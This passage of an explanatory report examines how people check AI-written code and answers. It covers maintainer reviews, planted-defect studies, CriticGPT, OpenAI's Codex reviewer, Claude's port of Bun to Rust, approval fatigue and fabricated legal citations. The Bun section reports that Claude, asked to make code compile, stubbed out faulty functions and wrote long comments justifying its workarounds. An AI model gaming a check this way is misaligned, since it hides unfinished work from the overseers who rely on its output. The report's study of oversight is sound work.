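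METR then repeated the exercise with four *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), they reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three established Python projects, along with 47 changes that people had written and the projects had adopted. The maintainers were not told which changes were AI-written. Five models from 2024 and 2025 had written the 296 changes to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real requests to open-source projects, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests.

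The maintainers would have accepted 68% of the human-written changes. METR's figures imply that they would have accepted about 38% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. METR divides the AI rate by the human rate to allow for the maintainers' strictness. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still not have been good enough.

These verdicts depend heavily on who is judging. The maintainers turned down about a third of the 47 human-written changes, even though the projects had already adopted all of them. On average, they rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points on which maintainers differ. Because the sample was small, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

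Some of the AI changes had more serious faults, even though all had passed the tests. Maintainers rejected some for failing to solve the original problem and others for breaking another part of the program. Many other rejections were for poor code quality, such as wordy code or ignoring the project's conventions. Code quality was the main area where Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was noticeably weaker at it than Anthropic's models.

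The models had only one attempt at each problem, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR also made the review easier for the models by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests. All five models and the benchmark are now well out of date. Baker (2026) notes in *Passing tests are not enough* that OpenAI had already argued in February that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress at the frontier, partly because of flaws in its tests.

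### How often programmers find hidden defects

The maintainers' reviews can't show how often people miss bugs, because nobody had an independent list of the bugs in each change. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted the defects themselves. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a *coding agent*, an AI system that edits the program directly. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an error that made an automatic check fail. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, which passed the check.

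The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people.

In 79% of the cases where participants left a defect in place, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Samuel Kaufman and colleagues, that also found programmers overconfident when judging AI-written material.

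Few participants had simply trusted the automatic check. The table shows how far they got.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest loss was among people whose checks were not specific to the task. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and a sensible test with a cancelled charge would miss it. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

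Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so this does not show that another five minutes of checking would have led the others to fix the defect. People fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on the choice of defects and may not apply to other programs. Some participants said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more carefully if a mistake could do real harm.

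### CriticGPT and what replaced it

A second AI model may suggest a test that the programmer has not thought of. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. To create the training and test material, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. They asked the contractors to use only bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

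Contractors from the same pool then reviewed altered programs without AI help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Graders compared the contractors' critiques with the models' without knowing who had written which. The graders had a description of the planted bug, so they could judge whether a critique had found it. They also recorded whether it made trivial complaints or reported bugs that didn't exist.

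CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both found many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The screening had made the bugs harder for AI critics to find, so it doesn't explain the models' lead. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also lacked the specialist knowledge a program required. But the models invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did.

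In a third arrangement, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist, though still more than contractors without AI. They often deleted comments but added them less often. This supports the argument of Jan Leike, one of the researchers, that people can judge a possible bug more easily than they can find one. However, reviewers who rarely add comments will seldom catch what the model misses.

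According to the paper's abstract, graders preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* says the 63% is how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's, so it is unclear which comparison the figure describes. The programs were also short, and bugs that people plant may differ from those a model makes on its own.

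OpenAI has since built a reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was unsuitable for everyday use. The Codex reviewer can search the whole project and run the code, which helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. OpenAI also accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if

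*p* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking the comment) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

is above zero, where *p* is the chance that the comment is right. Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a correct comment saves an hour, it is worth making when it is at least 21% likely to be right. If it saves only 10 minutes, it has to be at least 75% likely.

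By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI. Authors changed their code after 53% of its comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex. Many of the comments were therefore useful, but these figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. The same underlying model also writes code for Codex, so the reviewer may miss the kinds of mistakes that model tends to make. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

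### Porting Bun to Rust in 11 days

AI can now write far more code than a person can read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been causing crashes.

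The original code had 535,496 lines. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 worked on the translation at once, and the finished change added about a million lines. A person would have had to read 64 lines a minute, without sleeping, to finish them in those 11 days.

Sumner mostly supervised the process instead. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. When a mistake kept happening, Sumner changed the instructions. For example, when he asked Claude to make the code compile, it replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments defending its workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. He also read a lot of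 the code next to the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences.

Bun already had a large set of tests, written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Sumner accepted the new code into the project on 14 May, after he had confirmed that the tests were really running and the code had passed them on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

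By July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one line in the Zig version added a file to a list as part of checking a result. The Rust version used a kind of check that runs while developers are testing but is left out of the finished product. The step that added the file was left out too, so the feature worked for developers but sometimes failed for users. Someone comparing the two lines would have needed to know about this difference to notice the mistake.

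Another fault was easier to spot. A comment in the code marked the number 64 as a temporary stand-in for the correct value, but nobody replaced it. The wrong value cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Bun crashed on some real projects that exceeded the new limit.

The total number of faults is uncertain. An unofficial log, Changelog's *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), lists 36 security fixes in the week that Sumner accepted the code. Three weeks later, Changelog's *GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails* (2026) reported more fixes to memory handling. Some of these flaws may have come from the old version. Sumner's count also predates the first full release in Rust, which Bun (2026) dates to 20 August.

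Early use went well. Anthropic put the new version into its own coding tool, Claude Code, in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison found the names of hundreds of Rust files in his copy of the tool. The cloud company Prisma found that the translated version worked better than the previous release under Prisma's own conditions. About 4% of the Rust code was "unsafe", which means the programmer takes over some of the safety checks from Rust's compiler, and Prisma said this code still needed auditing.

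The port suggests that one engineer can supervise a million lines of AI code without reading them all, if there is a good way to check them. Few projects have one as good as Bun's, where the old program showed what the new one should do in almost every situation and the team had spent years building the tests. Someone writing a new program with AI has no older version to compare it with.

### How supervisors' attention lapses

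Supervising an agent involves a lot of waiting and approving. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about how they supervised agents. One reported scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked. Another at first examined what the AI did, but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

The experiment found some evidence of the same tendency. When a silent defect came directly after a task in which the automatic check had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Seeing correct code once may have been enough to make them less careful. But only six people had a task with correct code in between, and overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

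Participants improved over the six tasks, fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They saw their results at the halfway point, and some said learning about a failure made them check more thoroughly. As a group, they were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but they were better at recognising and fixing the defects. Six tasks are too few to show what happens in a long session.

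*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why longer sessions could be worse. An agent that keeps asking for permission can cause *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving. Supervisors can also lose *situation awareness*, their understanding of what the system is doing and why. Someone who has clicked "approve" for an hour without following the agent's plan may miss a strange step because they have nothing to compare it with.

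Mitchell and colleagues also cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. It draws partly on people's own accounts of losing focus, so it cannot show how quickly the share of errors they catch falls.

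Checking less after a success can be reasonable, since Lijo's calculation favours less checking when errors are rare. But one correct answer is very weak evidence that errors are rare.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating supervisors and designing the software to slow people down at important decisions. That may help with tiredness, but a rested supervisor can still run the wrong test. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that coding tools explain what a passed check establishes and point out which requirements nobody has tested. In the billing task, such a tool could have shown participants that none of the tests included a refund.

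## Ways of checking an AI answer, and the evidence that they work

Programmers can check code by running it, but people checking a written answer need other ways to find mistakes. They can answer the question themselves first, open the cited sources, redo the sums, consult other sources or ask an AI model for objections. Researchers have tested many of these methods, but on different tasks and with different models, so the results don't show which works best.

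### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who answer a question before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested answering first as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept a suggestion. The experiment had about 200 participants, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. The features significantly reduced overreliance compared with simpler designs that showed the AI's suggestion with an explanation.

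However, Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. Communications of the ACM describes a review of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, so many users will probably switch such a feature off if they can.

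People who answer first can still give up a right answer. The dermatology doctors in the study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues answered first, and they gave up 17 of their 48 right answers when CORA was wrong.

But the doctors' first answers would have been a good guide to what to look up. The doctor and CORA disagreed in between 219 and 263 of the 736 decisions, depending on how often they gave different wrong answers. Looking up only these disagreements would take about a third of the work of looking up everything, and would cover at least 48 of CORA's 92 errors. It would miss the errors where the doctor and CORA chose the same wrong answer.

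The main drawback is that the person has to do the task as well as check the AI's answer. Working out a rough answer is quicker and often good enough, since someone who expects a figure in the thousands will notice one in the millions.

### Opening the cited source

Looking up whether a court case or an article exists takes only a minute or two and requires almost no knowledge of the subject. Few checks are as easy and decisive, yet people often skip this one, even in court.

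In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting legal cases involving material invented by AI. He had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds them through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details.

According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on invented material. Charlotin also uses his own judgement to include some judicial decisions in which somebody alleged the use of AI but nobody confirmed it. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

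The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted or how many inventions the courts missed. It also covers the United States better than other countries, because American court records are easier to obtain. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in about the first half of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

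### A brief that nobody read

The California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025) shows how many people can skip the check. Amir Mostafavi, the plaintiff's lawyer in an employment dispute, drafted his appeal briefs himself and then "enhanced" them with ChatGPT. He ran the new versions through other AI tools to look for errors, but admitted that he filed them without reading them.

The court discovered that 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in the opening brief were fabricated and that some of the cases did not exist. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025) notes that the opposing lawyers had also missed the fabrications, and the court refused to award them legal fees.

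Mostafavi said he had not known that AI often invents legal sources. According to a summary by TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas prosecutors, the court replied that lawyers have a "fundamental duty" to read the authorities they cite. It ordered him to pay $10,000. He could have found the invented quotations by opening the cases, without knowing anything about AI.

The other AI tools were Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* by Mixon, the managing attorney of the court that decided the case. Mixon concludes that AI cannot verify AI. The case is weak evidence for this, because a lawyer who doesn't read his own brief may also overlook a warning about it.

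Scientists also leave invented sources in their work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

### Whether the source supports the claim

Checking that a cited source exists does not show that it is described accurately. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of real cases.

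AI tools that retrieve real documents before they answer can still hallucinate. In a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, legal research tools of this kind did so 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

The chemist Olga Lavinda has students judge each citation twice, first on whether the source exists and then on whether it supports the claim (Lavinda 2026, *Known Good, Known Bad*). The second judgement takes much longer because the student has to read and understand at least the relevant part of the source.

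An invented source doesn't prove that the claim it is cited for is false, either. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes an October 2026 ruling in which two High Court judges in England reviewed a prosecutor's decision to continue prosecuting a child. The written record of the decision cited a nonexistent 2024 case, *R v J*, three times. The prosecutor said she had meant a 2009 House of Lords case. The judges called this "unsatisfactory", but the false citation did not change the outcome. The child's lawyer accepted that several of the legal principles in the record were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others.

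According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the *Guardian* understood that the nonexistent case had come from an AI summary in an internet search. The judgment itself doesn't mention AI.

### Redoing the calculation

Repeating the arithmetic behind a figure will find a slip in the calculation, but not a wrong starting number.

Lavinda gave the free version of ChatGPT the results of a student experiment that turns cyclohexene into adipic acid. The student used 2.75 millilitres of cyclohexene, which could make at most 3.97 grams of adipic acid, and collected 2.20 grams, a yield of about 55%.

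In another version, Lavinda changed the amount of cyclohexene from 2.75 millilitres to 2.75 litres. ChatGPT accepted this, although it was far too much for a teaching laboratory. With that much cyclohexene, the hydrogen peroxide would run out first, so ChatGPT calculated the yield from the peroxide instead. That made the maximum about 4.3 grams and the yield 51.2%. ChatGPT also praised the purity of the product.

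A person who repeated this calculation with 2.75 litres would also get 51.2%. To find the mistake, they would need to check the laboratory notes or know roughly how much cyclohexene a student would use. When Lavinda challenged the result, ChatGPT said the unit was probably wrong but kept the figure of 51.2%, which is not the yield for 2.75 millilitres. A checker who finds one mistake therefore still needs to recalculate everything that depended on it.

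### Using sources the model did not supply

A model can invent the evidence for an answer as well as the answer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and opposing counsel challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the lawyers had stood by the fake cases.

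A search of court records would have settled the matter. Hicks describes free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project for comparing AI's legal work with real records. An ordinary internet search is less reliable, because the first result may be another AI answer. Readers can also no longer assume that an article exists just because other papers cite it, since some of those papers may contain the same invented reference.

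In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, search results shown without an AI verdict helped raters at first, but not after they had more practice. The AI system gathered the material for them, so the experiment didn't test how well people find independent sources themselves.

Searching can take hours, and it may not help with a new question or one on which the sources disagree.

### Asking the model what is wrong

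A user can ask the model for the strongest objection to its own answer. This takes a few seconds, plus the time to assess the objection. It works only if the model raises good objections to wrong answers without raising equally convincing ones to right answers.

Lavinda devised a test that anyone can run on a model or a human checker. The tester takes a case known to be correct and makes copies that each contain one deliberate mistake. The catch rate is the share of altered copies that the checker flags, and flagging the correct case counts as a false alarm.

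In July 2026, Lavinda tried this with the adipic acid results and five altered versions. She first asked ChatGPT to calculate the yield and evaluate the experiment. She then told it that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, without saying what. Finally, she asked it to go through the data line by line and point out anything impossible or inconsistent.

ChatGPT found three of the five mistakes at first and all five after the second message. The two it initially missed were the change from millilitres to litres and an amount of hydrogen peroxide too small to make the reported product. The line-by-line request came after it had found all five, so the test can't show whether that request would have worked by itself.

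The challenge also led ChatGPT to raise doubts about the correct version. It kept the right yield but suggested other ways of reporting it and asked for more detailed measurements. After the final request, it called the melting point "almost too good" given the yield, although a student can easily lose half of the product and still have a pure sample. In all six conversations, it responded to the challenge by agreeing that the teaching assistant might well be right.

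Lavinda ran each version only once and describes the test as a pilot. If the five mistakes were a random sample, finding three of them would be consistent with a true catch rate from about 15% to 95%. To be 95% confident that a checker catches more than 90% of mistakes, a tester would need to plant 29 mistakes and see it catch them all. Estimating the false alarm rate well would also require many correct cases.

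Until someone has done this, the user has to judge each objection on its merits. An objection that the quantity should be in millilitres is easy to act on, because the user can check it against the laboratory notes. A remark that something looks too good gives the user nothing definite to check.

### Using a second model as critic

A second model may notice something that the first one missed. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tests how well two models can find mistakes in research papers. The papers were submissions to a 2026 AI conference and postdate both models' training data.

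Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers and made sure that each was detectable. For example, one paper's results showed that a method made a program 2.25 times as fast, and Alharbi changed the number in the abstract to 2.5. The models reviewed each paper either with an ordinary request or with added instructions to compare the abstract with the results and the text with the figures. On average, they found 12.1% of the errors with the ordinary request and 22.2% with the added instructions.

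| Share of planted errors found, reading text only | Qwen2.5-VL | Pixtral-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claims | 28% | 67% |
| Numbers that contradict the results | 1% | 36% |
| Trends stated the wrong way round | 0% | 0% |
| All errors | 11% | 18% |
| All errors, with instructions to verify | 22% | 25% |

The first four rows are for ordinary requests. The models found fewer errors overall when they also received the papers' figures. Half of the reviews they wrote without the figures described the figures anyway.

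The models' overall ratings were no more useful. Human reviewers gave an average score of 3.4 to clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones. The models gave about 7 to both groups when they read only the text.

Both models are old and open-weight, so the results are a poor guide to today's frontier models. The newer models that graded the Ramanujan Challenge caught at least 88% of the flawed written proofs, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. Alharbi also didn't test whether human reviewers would have found the planted errors, or report how often the models flagged correct material as wrong.

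An answer is only slightly more likely to be right if a weak critic finds nothing wrong with it. If 5% of answers are wrong and a critic catches 22% of those without raising any false alarms, 3.9% of the answers it passes will still be wrong.

A critic is more useful when it points to something a person can check, as CriticGPT did for the contractors reviewing code. It should also be as independent of the first model as possible. Two models trained on similar material may make the same mistake, and a critic that sees the first model's reasoning may accept a wrong answer because of it. Sumner withheld the writer's reasoning from the AI reviewers of Bun's code. A user can do the same by giving the critic only the answer and the original data.

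### Showing how uncertain the model is

If a model's stated confidence is lower when it is wrong, users can focus on checking the answers with the lowest confidence. This worked in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, but confidence was a much weaker guide to which answers were wrong in the later study by Shi and colleagues.

Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on overreliance on AI and found that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", can reduce it. AI critiques of the model's own answers also helped.

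*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) also tested whether seeing an AI's probabilities can improve people's own calibration. In the study, 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a *blast*, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each judgement. Finally, they judged new cells without feedback or AI predictions.

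The AI was right about 94% of the time. The researchers showed its predictions to three groups in different ways. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, most of which were close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only whether the AI classified the cell as a blast.

At the start, nearly half of the participants' estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%, but they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. Calibration improved only in the group that saw the overcautious probabilities, where the typical gap between people's estimates and the actual share of blasts fell from about 25 percentage points to 20.

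All three groups became slightly better at classifying cells, with no clear difference between them. The group with the cautious AI learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells to be less certain about. Such training might lead people to check AI answers more often, but it probably wouldn't help them choose which ones to check. Participants did the final test alone and in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would accept fewer wrong AI answers or how long the improvement lasts.

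A display that teaches people caution may also lead them to make worse decisions while they are using it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more certain, because they trusted it more.

### Reading the model's explanation

Users can easily ask a model to explain its answer. The explanation seems to show the model's reasoning, but it can be convincing even when the answer is wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Explanations misled Jain and colleagues' raters in the same way.

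Microsoft's review is more favourable to explanations that help users verify an answer. For example, "The yield is 2.20 grams divided by a maximum of 3.97 grams" gives the reader two numbers to trace back to the experiment, while "The yield is 55% because the reaction went well" gives them nothing to check. An explanation of the first kind helps only if the reader does the checking.

### Checking one answer from start to finish

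Suppose that a town council officer asks an AI model whether to replace the streetlights. The town, the answer, the research and all the figures in this example are invented. The model replies:

> Replacing the town's 1,200 sodium lamps with LEDs would save 453,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, worth about $91,000. It would also reduce burglary by 21% (Hartwell and Osei, 2019).

She starts with the arithmetic. A sodium lamp uses 150 watts and an LED uses 60, so each replacement saves 90 watts, or 0.09 kilowatts. The lamps are on for 4,200 hours a year, and electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour.

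1,200 × 0.09 × 4,200 = 453,600 kilowatt-hours

453,600 × $0.20 = $90,720

The arithmetic is right. She then looks at last year's electricity bill, which the model had not seen. Running 1,200 sodium lamps should have cost $151,200, but the bill was only $120,960 because 400 of the lamps are already LEDs, according to the town's equipment list. Replacing the other 800 would save 302,400 kilowatt-hours, or $60,480, so the model had overstated the saving by half.

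Next, she looks up the citation. The article exists, but Hartwell and Osei studied thefts from vehicles in car parks. These thefts fell by 21% after the car parks' owners installed LEDs. The article contains nothing about burglary, so it doesn't support the claim.

The claim could still be true. She asks a second model for the strongest objection and gets the answer that many burglaries happen during the day. This is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show what happens at night. She finds two other studies, but their results conflict.

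She could keep going, but each further check costs more. A check is worth doing if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *k*,

where *p* is the chance that the answer contains the mistake, *r* is the chance that the check would reveal it, *L* is the loss that finding it would prevent, and *k* is the cost of the check. The loss therefore has to be greater than *k*/(*pr*). The table measures losses and costs in staff time, using her rough guesses before each check.

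| Check | Time needed | Chance of a mistake | Chance the check reveals it | Worth doing if the mistake would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the saving with the electricity bill | 5 minutes | 10% | 80% | About an hour |
| Open the cited article | 15 minutes | 20% | 90% | About an hour and a half |
| Read more studies of burglary | 8 hours | 50% | 40% | 40 hours |
| Try LEDs in some streets and compare burglaries | 400 hours | 50% | 70% | About 1,140 hours |

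The first two checks are clearly worthwhile. A wrong savings figure would leave the council's budget about $30,000 a year short, and a false citation in a public report would take more than an hour and a half to deal with. The guesses would have to be very far off for either check not to be worthwhile.

Whether the officer needs to keep checking the burglary claim depends on what the council plans to do with it. If the council wants to replace the lamps to save electricity, she can report a saving of about $60,000 a year and leave burglary out. She can then stop checking the claim, because nobody will rely on it.

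If the council is instead choosing between LEDs and better door locks to reduce burglary, the choice may depend on the claim. Another day of reading would then be worthwhile, and a trial in some streets might be too. If the council has to decide before she has better evidence, she should tell the council that she cannot judge whether LEDs reduce burglary. She has no good reason to accept the figure of 21% or to say that the effect is zero.
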